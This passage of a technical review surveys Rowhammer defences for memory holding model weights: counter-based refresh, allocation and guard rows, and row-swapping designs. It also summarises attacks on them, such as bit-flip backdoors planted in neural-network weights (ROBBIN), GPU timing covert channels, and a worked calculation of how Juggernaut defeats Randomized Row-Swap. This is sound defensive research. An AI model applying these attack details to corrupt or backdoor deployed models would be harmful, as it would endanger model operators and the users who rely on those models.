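The count can go higher if several rows reach 64 together, because each alert may treat only one of them. The table shows four rows, with one RFM command per alert and one activation required between an RFM command and the next alert. The chip always treats the row with the highest count, or the one that reached that count first if two are tied.

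| Event | Row A | Row B | Row C | Row D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| A causes an alert, then three more activations | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Chip treats A; B causes an alert, then three more | 0 | 67 | 66 | 66 |
| Chip treats B; C causes an alert, then three more | 0 | 0 | 68 | 68 |
| Chip treats C; D causes an alert, then three more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72 |

Row D reaches 72 activations before the chip treats it. With many more rows, a row can reach at most 99 activations for an alert level of 64, and 161 for a level of 128, according to Qureshi and Qazi. A manufacturer therefore has to set the alert level about 35 activations below the chip's threshold. PRAC can't protect memory with a threshold below about 40 to 50, but all measured thresholds for ordinary hammering are far higher.

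### Choosing which rows to treat

The standard doesn't specify how the chip should choose which rows to treat, and a poor method can undo the benefit of exact counting. Panopticon, the Microsoft design that inspired PRAC, queues rows when they reach a set number of activations and treats them in order of arrival. A row can collect many more activations while it waits. Qureshi and Qazi calculate that a row could reach 1,152 activations in a version configured for a threshold of 128. Woo and colleagues found a worse problem when they combined Panopticon with PRAC's 180-nanosecond delay. If the queue is full, a row may not be added to it and can go untreated for the rest of the refresh window, receiving over 100,000 activations. Both results come from analysis of the published design, not from attacks on real chips.

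Qureshi and Qazi's design, MOAT, tracks only the row with the highest count in each bank, while QPRAC keeps a short list of rows ranked by count. Both designs therefore treat the most heavily hammered rows first, and each needs at most 15 bytes of storage per bank outside the rows.

PARA and Graphene work in the memory controller instead. PARA keeps no counts. After each activation, it refreshes the row's neighbours with a small fixed probability. For a threshold of 3,000 activations per aggressor, Taneja and Qureshi use a probability of 1 in 150. To flip a bit between two aggressors, an attacker needs 6,000 activations in total without a single one of these refreshes, and the chance of that is

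$$\left(1-\frac{1}{150}\right)^{6000}\approx 4\times 10^{-18}.$$

Graphene keeps a table of the most active rows. An attacker can make about 620,000 activations in a bank during DDR5's refresh window, so at most 413 rows can reach 1,500 activations, and a table of 416 entries can track them all. The limit is 1,500, half the threshold, because the controller clears the table at regular intervals and an attacker could hammer the same row just before and just after a clear. Ordinary programs cause almost no extra refreshes, but the controller must search all 416 entries at every activation. According to Taneja and Qureshi, this search is the main reason no one has adopted such a table commercially.

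| Design | Location | Threshold tolerated | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARA | controller | 3,000 | 3.5% of bandwidth under constant activations |
| Graphene | controller | 3,000 | almost no slowdown; 1,560 bytes per bank |
| MOAT, alert at 128 | memory chip | 161 | about 0%, plus longer row timing |
| MOAT, alert at 64 | memory chip | 99 | 0.28%, plus longer row timing |
| QPRAC, alert at 32 | memory chip | 71 | 0.8%, plus longer row timing |

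QPRAC's slowdown disappears if the chip also treats the most active row during ordinary refreshes. PARA's slowdown depends on how the controller groups its refreshes, since each command stalls several banks. Without careful grouping, PARA's slowdown would be about 28%.

Microsoft's Azure Cobalt 200 server processor uses Sigries, which combines PARA with a small Graphene-style table. The table handles normal programs, and the controller switches to random refreshes when an access pattern overflows it. Taneja and Qureshi found a weakness in the switch back to the table, which restarts from zero even though some rows may already have hundreds of untreated activations. They estimate that an attacker who moved between different parts of memory could get a row past the threshold in about a second, compared with 13 years for PARA alone. Microsoft hasn't published Sigries's settings, so the researchers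 inferred them, and they did not attack a real server. They also assumed a threshold of 3,000, so passing it would not necessarily cause a flip in memory with a higher threshold.

In *Memory Band-Aid*, Fiedler, Juffinger and colleagues (2026) limit how fast an untrusted program can access each bank, so that no row can reach the threshold and none has to be tracked. They estimate that this would slow realistic programs by 0% to 9.4%. But current processors can limit only a program's total memory traffic, and a limit strict enough to be safe made some programs take up to 4.3 times as long.

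### The cost of updating the counters

The slowdowns for MOAT and QPRAC compare each design with a system that never has alerts. They seem to leave out PRAC's largest cost, which is the time needed to update a counter whenever a row closes. Qureshi and Qazi list the changes in DDR5's timing:

| Step | Without PRAC | With PRAC |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time a row stays open | 32 ns | 16 ns |
| Time to close a row | 16 ns | 36 ns |
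| Shortest time between activations in a bank | 48 ns | 52 ns |

Taneja and Qureshi report that PRAC causes an overall slowdown of about 8.4%, even when no one is attacking. Tripling the refresh rate caused the same slowdown in the Phoenix tests, though PRAC gives a much stronger guarantee. A language model on a CPU would probably slow down less, because it reads its weights in order and takes a lot of data from each row before closing it.

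Chronus, another design based on PRAC, avoids most of the delay by keeping the counters in separate rows. *CnC-PRAC* (2025) points out that every activation of a data row then also activates a counter row, which can increase energy use by over 10%.

### Forced alerts and timing leaks

An attacker who can't flip bits can still cause alerts on purpose. With an alert level of 64 and one RFM command per alert, a full cycle takes about 580 nanoseconds, in which a bank can make four activations instead of the usual 11. If alerts followed one another without a break, memory would run at 36% of its normal rate. The worst pattern Qureshi and Qazi found reduced activations by 52%. They don't consider this a serious new threat, because an attacker can already slow other programs by a similar amount through ordinary competition for memory.

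The same kind of attack has worked on real GPUs. Nazaraliyev and colleagues tested four NVIDIA GeForce cards: two RTX 4060s, an RTX 3080 and an RTX 3070 Ti. One program could make others sharing the GPU run 4.8 times slower on average by pushing a bank's counter to its upper limit.

The counters also leak information, because programs with data in the same bank share a counter. A program that measures its own delays can detect how active the others are. The team used this to send hidden messages between two programs at over 50 kilobytes per second per bank, with a 0.03% error rate. They could also identify which application another user was running, with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed and false matches) of up to 95%. For a model service, the leak could reveal what kind of program is running, but it doesn't expose or change the weights.

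PRAC leaks information in similar ways. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes hidden communication through the delays that follow an alert. *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) presents timing attacks on PRAC and proposes a defence. Defences that respond only when a row is busy will reveal something about how programs use memory unless the controller hides or evens out the delays.

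### Disturbance that a counter can miss

PRAC adds one to a row's count each time the row closes, no matter how long it was open. RowPress exploits this by keeping rows open longer. In the test-board experiments on HBM2, this greatly reduced the number of activations needed to flip a bit.

An ordinary program has much less control over how long a row stays open. Jattke and colleagues connected an oscilloscope to a PC's memory and repeated an earlier RowPress attack. The rows stayed open for at most 293 nanoseconds, which halved the number of activations needed to flip a bit. The earlier study had reported a 17.6-fold reduction for its most effective pattern. Halving the alert level would make up for the reduction seen on the PC.

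The controller can also close rows sooner. MOAT, QPRAC and *From Fleet to Lab* all leave RowPress out of their security analysis, assuming a measure like this deals with it. GPUs may already be harder to attack with RowPress, since Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that GPU memory controllers close a row soon after its last access.

ColumnDisturb, which Lin and colleagues list among newer forms of disturbance, is harder to handle with this scheme. It acts along the bitlines, which cells in many rows share, so it can affect rows far from the aggressor. A counter could still identify the aggressor, but an RFM command gives the chip time to refresh only about five rows. Refreshing every row on the same bitlines would take far longer.

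### Have attacks already defeated PRAC?

*Memory Band-Aid* also states that Jattke and others saw bit flips on systems with PRAC, which would be strong evidence against the approach, but the claim appears to be a mistake. It cites *ZENHAMMER* (Jattke, Wipfli and colleagues, 2024), which reports flips on one of ten DDR5 modules. JEDEC had only just added PRAC to the standard at the time, and Google, which helped to define PRAC, later wrote that current DDR5 systems did not support it.

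*McSee* studied RFM, not PRAC. Jattke and colleagues first read the settings of 29 DDR5 modules and found that 55% listed valid RFM limits. Sources differ on how many modules require RFM. The conference slides give one module, the web summary gives 14%, and the paper's abstract gives a third.

They then hammered two SK Hynix modules and recorded every command on the memory connection. One module required RFM, with a lower limit of 56 activations, and the other didn't. The tests used two Intel desktop processors (Core i7-12700K and i7-13700K) and one from AMD (Ryzen 7 7700X). None of the three sent any RFM commands, even to the module that required them.

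The newer Intel processor had a defence much like PARA. It refreshed an aggressor's neighbours after about one in 1,100 activations (0.091%), which is too rarely to be reliable. The team calculated that an attacker would have about a 50% chance of getting past it within an hour on memory with a threshold of 13,200. With a threshold of 18,800, it would take up to a week. The attacker would also have to get past the chip's own targeted refresh.

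### What is in use at the end of 2026?

A memory standard can include a feature that products don't use, as the McSee tests showed for RFM. Semiconductor Engineering's *DRAM's Whac‑A‑Mole Security Crisis* lists which memory types support RFM and a newer command, directed refresh management (DRFM), which lets the controller specify the aggressor row. It says that GDDR memory supports neither, but Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite the GDDR6 standard as including RFM. Their account is more convincing because the delays they measured also fit it.

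| Memory | Features in the standard | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| DDR5 | RFM, DRFM, optional PRAC | no RFM commands from three desktop processors; no PRAC in current systems, according to Google |
| GDDR6, GDDR6X | RFM, though sources disagree | delays that fit RFM on four GeForce cards |
| GDDR7 | neither RFM nor DRFM, according to Semiconductor Engineering | unclear |
| HBM3 | RFM | unclear |
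| HBM4 | DRFM | unclear |

Before the Phoenix presentation in May 2026, Google said it expected PRAC in upcoming versions of DDR5 and in LPDDR6, the next low-power type. Some newer modules may therefore have it by now. But today's vulnerable DDR5 modules could remain in service for more than a decade, according to Taneja and Qureshi, who note that large cloud companies have begun to reuse memory from retired servers.

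The evidence is even thinner for AI accelerators. Lin and colleagues found that the GDDR6 chips on NVIDIA's Ampere workstation cards relied on targeted refresh and used it only about once every 72 refresh intervals. The researchers list PRAC among the defences that could be applied to GPU memory and say its costs there remain unexplored, which suggests they knew of no GPU that used it. Accelerators with HBM3 could use RFM, but support in the standard doesn't show that their controllers send the commands.

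## Can placement keep weights out of an attacker's reach?

Refresh and activation counting reduce the number of flips. Placement keeps valuable data away from the rows an attacker can hammer, on the assumption that some flips will still happen. Software can do this with little overhead on CPU servers, but on GPUs only the manufacturer has the necessary control over memory.

### How far hammering reaches

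Most flips occur in the rows next to an aggressor row. The Half-Double attack reached one row further, and Zhang and colleagues cite measurements in which hammering flipped bits up to six rows away. But hammering rows in one bank doesn't disturb other banks. Each bank is also divided into subarrays, which are electrically separate blocks of 512 to 2,048 rows. *Siloz* (Loughlin, Rosenblum and colleagues, 2023) reports that cells in one subarray can't disturb cells in another.

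An operating system can use these limits only if it knows which rows hold each page of memory. The memory controller turns an address into a bank, row and column, and the chip may then rearrange the rows internally. Zhang and colleagues note that rows with consecutive numbers may not be next to each other, and that the two halves of one row can lie in different places. Manufacturers publish little about either step, but researchers have worked out both for many CPU systems.

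The controller also spreads each 4-kilobyte page over many banks so that it can fetch the parts in parallel. On typical servers, all the parts are in rows with the same number. *Preventing Rowhammer Exploits via Low-Cost Domain-Aware Memory Allocation* (Saxena, Wang and Daglis, 2024) calls such a set of rows a global row. The test server had 128 banks with 8-kilobyte rows, so a global row held 1 MB, or 256 pages. Pages in the same global row can't hammer each other, because opening a row also recharges it. Software therefore needs to separate tenants only across nearby global rows.

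### Separating the kernel from everything else

*CAn't Touch This* (Brasser, Davi and colleagues, 2016) presents CATT, which divides each memory bank into a part for the operating system's kernel and a part for user programs, with one unused guard row between them. The scheme takes up about 0.003% of memory and caused no measurable slowdown. The team ran a known page-table attack against it for 48 hours on each of three vulnerable computers. The attack usually succeeds 5% of the time, so about 175 of the roughly 3,500 attempts per machine should have worked, but none did.

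CATT does little to protect model weights. A model server is a user program, so its weights are in the same part of memory as an attacker's data. Brasser and colleagues suggested giving each program its own region but didn't build this, and they warned that it could fragment memory.

Later attacks also got around the kernel boundary. *ZebRAM* (Konoth, Oliverio and colleagues, 2018) cites one that flipped bits in the code of sudo. It says the page cache blurs the line between kernel and user memory. Weight files are also held in the page cache. *CATTmew* (2018) describes an attack that exploits kernel buffers that user programs can access.

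A program can hammer kernel rows it cannot access directly, because its ordinary memory accesses can make the processor read page tables stored in those rows. Saxena and colleagues therefore argue that each page of a page table needs its own isolated region.

### A guard row beside every data row

ZebRAM stores ordinary data only in every second row, so hammering those rows can flip bits only in the rows between them. This removes the need to decide which programs to separate.

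Leaving those rows empty would waste half the memory, so Konoth and colleagues use them as swap space, a slower area for data that programs haven't used recently. Software checks and repairs this data when moving it back to ordinary memory. A cache limits accesses to the swap rows, so an attacker can't use those rows to hammer the ordinary data.

The design slowed the SPEC CPU 2006 benchmarks by 5%, but Saxena and colleagues report a threefold slowdown when programs used 70% of memory. A language model would run much more slowly if some of its weights ended up in swap, because generating each token requires all of them.

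ZebRAM relies on hammering affecting only adjacent rows, an assumption that Half-Double disproved. Using two guard rows for each data row takes up 67% of memory. Loughlin and colleagues state that modern server modules need four, which would take up 80%. Saxena and colleagues add that guard rows are no longer safe even for data that software checks for errors, since hammering can flip more bits than the software can repair.

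### Guard rows for 14 GB of weights

Guard rows take up a lot of memory only when a tenant's data are split into many pieces. On the server that Saxena and colleagues describe, 14 GB of weights (about 7.5 billion FP16 values) fill 14,336 global rows of 1 MB each.

Let $g$ be the number of rows that hammering can reach across, and $r$ the number of separate runs of rows that hold the weights. Each run needs $g$ guard rows in front of it. The guard rows behind it count towards the next tenant's share. The extra memory is then

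$$g \times r \times 1\text{ MB}.$$

If the weights are in one contiguous block, $r=1$. In the worst case, other tenants' pages separate every row of weights from the next, and $r=14{,}336$. The table also includes an intermediate case with 1,024 runs of 14 rows.

| Reach of hammering | One block | Runs of 14 rows | Single rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 row | 1 MB | 1 GB | 14 GB |
| 2 rows | 2 MB | 2 GB | 28 GB |
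| 4 rows | 4 MB | 4 GB | 56 GB |
| 6 rows | 6 MB | 6 GB | 84 GB |

Protecting a contiguous block of weights takes negligible extra memory, even if hammering reaches six rows. If each row of weights were guarded separately, the weights and their guard rows would take 98 GB of the server's 128 GB.

Mixing other tenants' pages into the same rows as the weights doesn't help, because any tenant with a page in a row can open that row and hammer the rows beside it. Each mixed row therefore needs its own guard rows.

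An ordinary memory allocator won't reliably provide a contiguous block. Saxena and colleagues cite a finding that server memory becomes fragmented within an hour of running normal workloads. A model loaded just after startup may get long runs of rows, while one loaded later may be split into many pieces. To provide a contiguous block reliably, the operating system would have to reserve the space in advance.

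### Whole subarrays for each virtual machine

Siloz avoids most guard rows by using the boundaries between subarrays. It is a modified hypervisor, the software that runs several customers' virtual machines on one server. Siloz combines at least one subarray from every bank into a group and gives each group to a single virtual machine. On the test server, with 192 banks, 1,024 rows per subarray and 8-kilobyte rows, a group holds

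$$192 \times 1{,}024 \times 8\text{ KB} = 1.5\text{ GB}.$$

Siloz's average performance stayed within 0.5% of an ordinary hypervisor's because a virtual machine can still read from all the banks in parallel.

The 14 GB of weights would need ten groups, totalling 15 GB, and the virtual machine could use the remaining gigabyte for other data. The weights wouldn't need more groups if hammering reached more rows, as long as it still stopped at the subarray boundary. Loughlin and colleagues expect the boundary to stop RowPress too. ColumnDisturb, which acts along bitlines, would need a separate test.

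Besides isolating customers' data, a system must protect the hypervisor's page tables, which determine what memory each virtual machine can reach. If a customer flipped a bit in the table for its own machine, it might gain access to another group. Siloz therefore puts these tables among guard rows, in a reserved area of 32 rows per bank. Because the tables are small, the whole area takes only 0.024% of each bank.

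Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2025) demonstrated this danger with HyperHammer, an attack that compromised a hypervisor from inside a virtual machine, although it worked only on a very specific system configuration.

Siloz doesn't separate programs within a virtual machine, so it doesn't protect a model server from untrusted code running in the same virtual machine.

Large groups also waste memory when tenants are small. Saxena and colleagues imitated Siloz with 512 MB groups and gave each program its own region. On average, 33% of the server's 128 GB was reserved but unused, and only five of their ten sets of programs would run. Siloz was designed for large virtual machines, so this is a harsh test of it.

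### Smaller regions for individual programs

Citadel, an allocator proposed by Saxena and colleagues, reserves memory in chunks of 16 global rows, two of them guard rows. When a program needs more memory, Citadel tries to give it the next chunk, which then needs no guard rows of its own. Citadel puts programs with little data in a striped area like ZebRAM's, so the high overhead of striping applies to only a small part of memory.

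In the worst case, none of the chunks for 14 GB of weights would be adjacent, and the weights would need 1,024 chunks and 2 GB of guard rows, as in the middle column of the table. A program that loads one large file should need far fewer guard rows, since Citadel joins adjacent chunks when it can.

Across the ten sets of programs, Citadel's memory overhead averaged 7.4% of the server's total memory. Guard rows took 1.6%, and the other 5.8% was memory that programs had reserved but weren't using. The highest overhead was 15.8%. Using four guard rows per chunk instead of two raised the average only to 9%. Managing the memory took less than 1% of running time.

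These results assume that row numbers match the physical order of the rows. Many server modules rearrange rows internally, which makes it harder to join chunks. Saxena and colleagues estimate that the overhead could then approach 25%.

The prototype also doesn't yet isolate page tables. The team imitated the memory cost by creating thousands of extra one-page programs.

Shared files are another difficulty for model weights. In DeepHammer, the attacker used a read-only mapping of the victim's weight file. The Citadel prototype turns off memory sharing, so this attacker would get a separate copy. But several server processes that use the same model would also need separate copies, unless the operator put them all in one trusted region. Saxena and colleagues suggest moving shared pages into the striped area. That takes little extra memory for small libraries, but with two guard rows per data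 row, 14 GB of weights would take up 42 GB.

### Moving pages and slowing programs

Copy-on-Flip, a software defence for servers with ECC, moves data after an attack has begun. Loughlin and colleagues explain that it treats corrected errors as a sign of hammering and relocates the affected page. ECCploit and ECC.fail both caused many corrected errors while searching for weak cells, so moving pages would disrupt that search.

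Copy-on-Flip can't move some kernel pages, and it responds only after a flip has occurred. Even a corrected flip can reveal something about data in nearby rows. This matters for private models. Zhang and colleagues list an attack, DeepSteal, that leaks a network's weights. On DDR5, on-die ECC would also hide the single flips that Copy-on-Flip relies on as a warning.

Memory Band-Aid, the per-bank access limit described earlier, doesn't depend on placement at all. Fiedler and colleagues based their limits on ten DDR4 modules, the weakest of which needed 7,000 activations per aggressor. They assume that the chip's targeted refresh forces an attacker to hammer at least nine rows, which means 63,000 activations in 64 milliseconds. If each activation fetches 64 bytes, the attacker has to read about

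$$\frac{63{,}000 \times 64\text{ bytes}}{0.064\text{ s}} = 63\text{ MB per second}$$

from one bank. A limit of about 50 MB per second would prevent the attack. On a machine with 256 banks, a program that spread its accesses evenly could still read about 12.5 GB per second.

The assumption about targeted refresh is important. If an attacker could succeed with only two aggressor rows, 14 MB per second would be enough.

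The overhead of 0% to 9.4% given earlier is a range of averages for different machines. On the AMD desktop with the 9.4% average, one mathematics benchmark took more than twice as long. Current processors can limit only total memory traffic. With that limit set low enough to be safe, the same desktop's benchmarks took 5.3 times as long on average. The lowest limit available on the two Intel servers was too high to stop an attack.

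A model's owner could slow only the untrusted programs running alongside the model server, but in a public cloud those programs belong to other paying customers.

The design also sets its limits per thread. Fiedler and colleagues note that no one has yet hammered a single bank from several CPU threads. But GPU attacks depend on running many threads at once, so a GPU version of the design would have to limit each tenant's total accesses to a bank.

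### Obstacles on GPUs

The owner of a GPU can't simply install an allocator like Citadel, because NVIDIA's driver decides which physical memory each program receives. NVIDIA also doesn't publish the row layout, which makes it harder for owners to defend their cards. Lin and colleagues assume in GPUThor that attackers can still work out the layout from timing measurements, as earlier GPU attacks did.

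The size of memory pages may cause another difficulty. The A6000's 48 GB of memory and its bank size imply about 384 banks with 2 KB rows. If the controller spread data over all of them, as a server does, a global row would hold 768 KB. One of the driver's 2 MB pages would cover two full global rows and part of at least one more, so neighbouring pages would often share a row. The driver could create two complete guard rows by leaving a whole page unused between tenants. These unused pages would take up almost no memory if the 14 GB of weights were in one contiguous block, but 14 GB if other tenants' pages separated all the pages of weights.

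Sharing a GPU by taking turns doesn't replace this separation, because every customer's data stay in memory while another's program runs.

The driver would have to isolate page tables as carefully as the weights. An attacker who changes a page-table entry can reach the weights wherever they are, as in the GPU page-table attacks. If each entry takes 8 bytes, mapping all 48 GB in 2 MB pages needs only about 192 KB of entries, which would be easy to surround with guard rows. With 4 KB pages, the entries would take 96 MB, so the driver would need a larger protected area or a limit on small pages.

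NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) is the closest existing equivalent to Siloz. It divides a card into instances that each have their own share of the processor and memory. The GPUHammer team wrote that this keeps an attacker and a victim out of the same memory bank. NVIDIA also describes each instance as having separate memory controllers, which supports this. Every row belongs to a single bank, so MIG instances very probably have separate physical rows and need no guard rows between them.

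Neither account is based on a hammering test. The Ampere workstation cards on which researchers have caused flips don't offer MIG. The A100 and A30 offer it, but researchers have found no flips on them, so a test across the MIG boundary would have had no flips to detect.

The effect of a tenant flipping a bit in its own page table is also unclear. If the hardware checks every address against the instance's limits, the changed entry would be useless, but if only the page tables enforce those limits, the tenant might reach another customer's weights.

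### Placement as part of the attack

Attackers can use placement too. In the ROBBIN backdoor attack, Roy and colleagues started with a map of the weak cells in a memory module. For each page of a model's weights, they calculated which memory pages had the flips that would most help the backdoor. They tested the best 20 candidates and chose one that strengthened the backdoor without reducing normal accuracy too much. The attacker then has to make the operating system put each page of weights in the chosen place before hammering.

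This let the team use flips that would otherwise have spoiled the attack. The single-bit attack OneFlip doesn't account for other bits that will flip. When Roy and colleagues tried it on the image classifier VGG-16, the extra flips reduced normal accuracy to between 52.5% and 75.2%, depending on the memory module. ROBBIN kept it above 85% on all three modules and hammered at most 130 memory pages. In a further test on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the backdoor worked 97.7% of the time and accuracy fell from 88.8% to 84.9%.

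However, the success rates overstate what the flips achieved. The backdoor's trigger is a patch that the attacker adds to an image, and on the smaller of the two main classifiers this patch often caused the desired mistake even with undamaged weights. On one module, it did so 62% of the time with 8-bit weights and 49% with 32-bit weights, and the bit flips raised these rates to 95% and 90%.

Roy and colleagues propose using the same map as a defence, by keeping weights off every page with a known weak cell. On that module, this removed the entire effect of the flips and raised accuracy from about 85% back to its normal 91%. But 36.7% of the module's pages had weak cells, as did 7.1% and 60.9% of the pages on the other two modules. The system could still use those pages for other data, except page tables and anything else sensitive.

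Brasser and colleagues had tried a stricter version in 2016, which stopped all software from using the vulnerable pages. On their three computers, this took at most 133 of about two million pages out of use. Konoth and colleagues cite later tests in which over 95% of memory locations were vulnerable, so blocking them all would leave almost no memory to use. They also saw the pattern of flips change over time on the same module, so even a complete map of vulnerable locations can go out of date.

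Attackers face the same problem if they can't control where the weights are placed in memory. When Roy and colleagues assigned weights to memory pages at random, the backdoor couldn't succeed more than 50% of the time without lowering the model's normal accuracy. Moving the weights after an attacker has prepared the flips could have a similar effect.

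## Does moving weight rows at run time stop a targeted attack?

A targeted attack depends on the chosen weights staying beside rows the attacker can hammer. Two designs from one research team try to prevent the attack inside the memory chip. One keeps moving the most sensitive weights, and the other blocks access to the rows next to them. Both worked in simulations on small image classifiers, but a memory chip can't move rows fast enough to protect a model of several gigabytes. Designs that move the row being hammered need no knowledge of the model and scale much better.

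### Ranking and moving the sensitive rows

In *DNN-Defender* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023), the defender first attacks a copy of the model. Using a small batch of test images, the defender calculates how strongly each weight bit affects the model's error, flips the most harmful bit, and repeats this until the model does no better than guessing. The defender then records those bits, restores them and runs the search again, skipping bits already on the list. Each further round adds bits to the list and increases the protection.

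Any row that holds a listed bit becomes a target row. The chip moves it with RowClone, which copies a whole row without sending the data to the processor. The controller opens a second row in the same subarray without closing the first, and the amplifiers on the bitlines, which still hold the first row's data, write it into the second. The copy takes less than 100 nanoseconds.

A swap has four steps:

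1. The chip copies a randomly chosen row into a reserved row.
2. It copies the target row into the random row's place.
3. It copies the reserved row into the target row's old place.
4. It copies another row that the attacker may be disturbing into the reserved row. This recharges that row's cells and provides the random row for the next swap.

Each swap after the first needs only three copies, because step 4 of one swap replaces step 1 of the next. At 90 nanoseconds per copy, each of these swaps takes 270 nanoseconds.

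DNN-Defender moves every target row again before an attacker has time to reach the Rowhammer threshold. It does this without counting activations or detecting attacks. With a threshold of 4,800 activations and 45 nanoseconds per activation, each target row has to move every 216 microseconds.

Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the memory layout and follows the target row to each new location. Moving the row can't hide it from such an attacker. The protection comes from copying the row, which opens it and recharges its cells. Refreshing the row would do the same in about a sixth of the time.

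### Results on small classifiers

The team simulated the memory circuits and flipped weight bits in software, without hammering real chips. They used 8-bit versions of four image classifiers: ResNet-20 and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 (a set of tiny pictures in ten categories), and ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on ImageNet.

Twenty chosen flips cut the accuracy of an unprotected ResNet-20 from 91.71% to 10.90%. With DNN-Defender, accuracy was still 91.71% after 1,150 attempted flips. But the unchanged accuracy follows from the design of the test, in which the defence protected the required number of vulnerable bits and every attempt on a protected bit failed.

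In a harder test, the attacker knew about the defence and looked for bits it didn't protect. When the defence protected 8,000 bits of VGG-11 instead of 2,000, the attacker needed about six times as many additional flips to do the same damage. With 24,000 bits protected, additional flips did about as little harm as random ones. On this basis, Zhou and colleagues claim that DNN-Defender reduces a targeted attack to the level of a random one.

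The paper describes the 24,000 bits as about 4% of the model, but common versions of VGG-11 have at least nine million weights, which would make the share about 0.03% or less.

The number of rows matters more than the number of bits. At one byte per weight, ResNet-20 fits in about 34 rows of 8 kilobytes, and a nine-million-weight VGG-11 fits in about 1,100. If the 24,000 listed bits are widely scattered, nearly every row of VGG-11 contains at least one, so moving those rows would protect almost the whole model, including bits that the test allowed the attacker to flip. The test therefore understates the protection for a small model, but it doesn't show that a short list of rows can protect a large one.

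### Locking the neighbouring rows

*DRAM-Locker* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) leaves the weights where they are and locks the rows beside them. A 56-kilobyte table lists the locked rows. The memory controller skips any ordinary read or write to them, so an attacker's requests don't open them, however many are sent.

If a program needs data from a locked row, the chip first swaps the row with an unlocked one, using three copies and a buffer row. The program then reads the data at the new location. After 1,000 more read and write instructions, the controller locks the row again. The weights themselves stay unlocked because the model uses them so often that the chip would have to keep unlocking them.

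The swaps can fail if a chip's components vary too much. In 10,000 simulated trials at each level of variation, the failure rate was 0.14% when components varied by up to 10%, and 9.6% when they varied by up to 20%. The accuracy tests used the higher rate, so 9.6% of attempted flips succeeded. ResNet-20 and VGG-11 still lost accuracy over 100 attempts, but more slowly. An attack that needs 20 successful flips would take about 208 attempts on average at that rate.

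Zhou and colleagues also estimate that the defence would hold for more than 500 days at a threshold of 1,000, even if 10% of row copies failed. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the accuracy tests, because an attacker can make many attempts in a day. A failed copy could also corrupt the data being moved, which the tests don't appear to include.

Locking is also harder with large models, because when a model fills a long run of rows, nearly every row beside a weight contains more weights. Locking these would force the chip to swap them each time the model ran. Locking only the rows at either end would avoid this, but those rows would then work much like guard rows and wouldn't stop an attacker who can read the weights through a shared file, as in DeepHammer.

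### Moving the attacker's row instead

General designs move rows with many activations, so they don't need information about which data are valuable. *Randomized Row-Swap* (Saileshwar, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tracks active rows in a table like Graphene's. For a Rowhammer threshold of 4,800, the controller swaps a row with a random one in the same bank whenever its activation count reaches a multiple of 800. Another table redirects later accesses to the new location.

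The data pass through buffers outside the memory chips, so the design works with ordinary chips. A swap takes 1.46 microseconds, but the controller usually has to undo an older swap too, which brings the total to 2.9 microseconds. The average slowdown across 78 simulated workloads was 0.4%.

After a swap, the attacker can't tell which address now leads to the old location and has to guess among the bank's 131,072 rows. There is time for about 1,575 guesses in a 64-millisecond refresh window, with 800 activations for each. To reach 4,800, six guesses must hit the same location. The chance of this happening somewhere in the bank is about

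$$131{,}072\times\binom{1575}{6}\times\left(\frac{1}{131{,}072}\right)^6\approx 5\times10^{-10}$$

per window. An attacker would need nearly four years of continuous hammering on average, or proportionally less time with many machines.

However, the swaps themselves activate rows. If an attacker keeps hammering the same address, each new swap activates that row's original location at least twice, to read the data stored there and to write other data in its place. An attack called Juggernaut uses these extra activations to break Randomized Row-Swap in less than a day.

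A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the attacker spends 1,200 of the 1,575 rounds on one address. Its original location receives 800 direct activations and about 2,400 from swaps, for a total of 3,200. Two correct guesses would supply the other 1,600. With 375 rounds left, the chance of two correct guesses is

$$\binom{375}{2}\times\left(\frac{1}{131{,}072}\right)^2\approx 4\times10^{-6}$$

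per window, so the attack would take a little over four hours on average.

The successor, Secure Row-Swap, moves a row straight from one random location to the next, which avoids the extra activations at its original location. A further version, Scalable and Secure Row-Swap, also detects attacks, so it can safely swap rows less often. It needs less than a third of the original design's storage and slows programs by 0.7% at a threshold of 1,200.

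### Quarantine and shuffling

In *AQUA* (Saxena, Saileshwar and colleagues, 2022), the controller moves a heavily used row into a reserved part of memory. If the attacker keeps hammering it there, the controller moves it to another reserved row and doesn't reuse any reserved location within the same refresh window. No location can therefore collect enough activations to reach the threshold, so the defence doesn't rely on keeping the new location secret.

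AQUA moves one row at a time into a reserved area instead of swapping two. It can wait longer before each move than the original Randomized Row-Swap because it doesn't have to allow for an attacker's lucky guesses. At a threshold of 1,000 activations, Randomized Row-Swap has to act after only 166. AQUA's reserved area at that threshold needs about 23,000 rows, or 1.1% of a 16-gigabyte memory.

| Design | Rowhammer threshold | Average slowdown in simulation |
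|---|---|---|
| Randomized Row-Swap | 4,800 | 0.4% |
| Randomized Row-Swap | 1,000 | 19.8% |
| Scalable and Secure Row-Swap | 1,200 | 0.7% |
| AQUA | 1,000 | 2.1% |

The designers used different simulated computers and programs, so small differences between these figures mean little. In the worst case, AQUA can slow a computer by a factor of three.

*SHADOW* (Wi, Park and colleagues, 2023) shuffles rows inside the chip during the extra time that RFM commands provide. It needs one spare row per subarray but no large table of active rows. Its protection depends on how often the controller sends RFM commands.

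For one of the three attacks they analyse, Wi and colleagues estimate the chance of a flip as

$$P=N\binom{N}{M}p^M(1-p)^N.$$

Here $N$ is the number of rows in a subarray, $M$ is the number of RFM intervals an attacker must spend hammering near the same victim, and $p$ is the chance of landing near it in any one interval. By default, $N=512$ and $p=3.5/512$.

At a threshold of 1,000, an RFM command every 80 activations would give $M=13$ and a 2.5% chance of a flip in 512 intervals. Those intervals pass in about two milliseconds, so this rate offers almost no protection. Shuffling more often, with a command every 32 activations, would give $M=32$ and very strong protection, reducing the chance to about $6\times10^{-18}$, but the extra commands take time from normal accesses.

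In DNN-Defender, Zhou and colleagues report that the general designs protected ResNet-20 less well. Accuracy was 75.65% after 342 flips with Randomized Row-Swap, 75.92% after 378 with Secure Row-Swap, and 88.80% after 985 with SHADOW. But the attacker in these tests could follow rows after each move, whereas Randomized Row-Swap assumes that the new locations stay secret. The tests didn't include AQUA, which doesn't need that secrecy.

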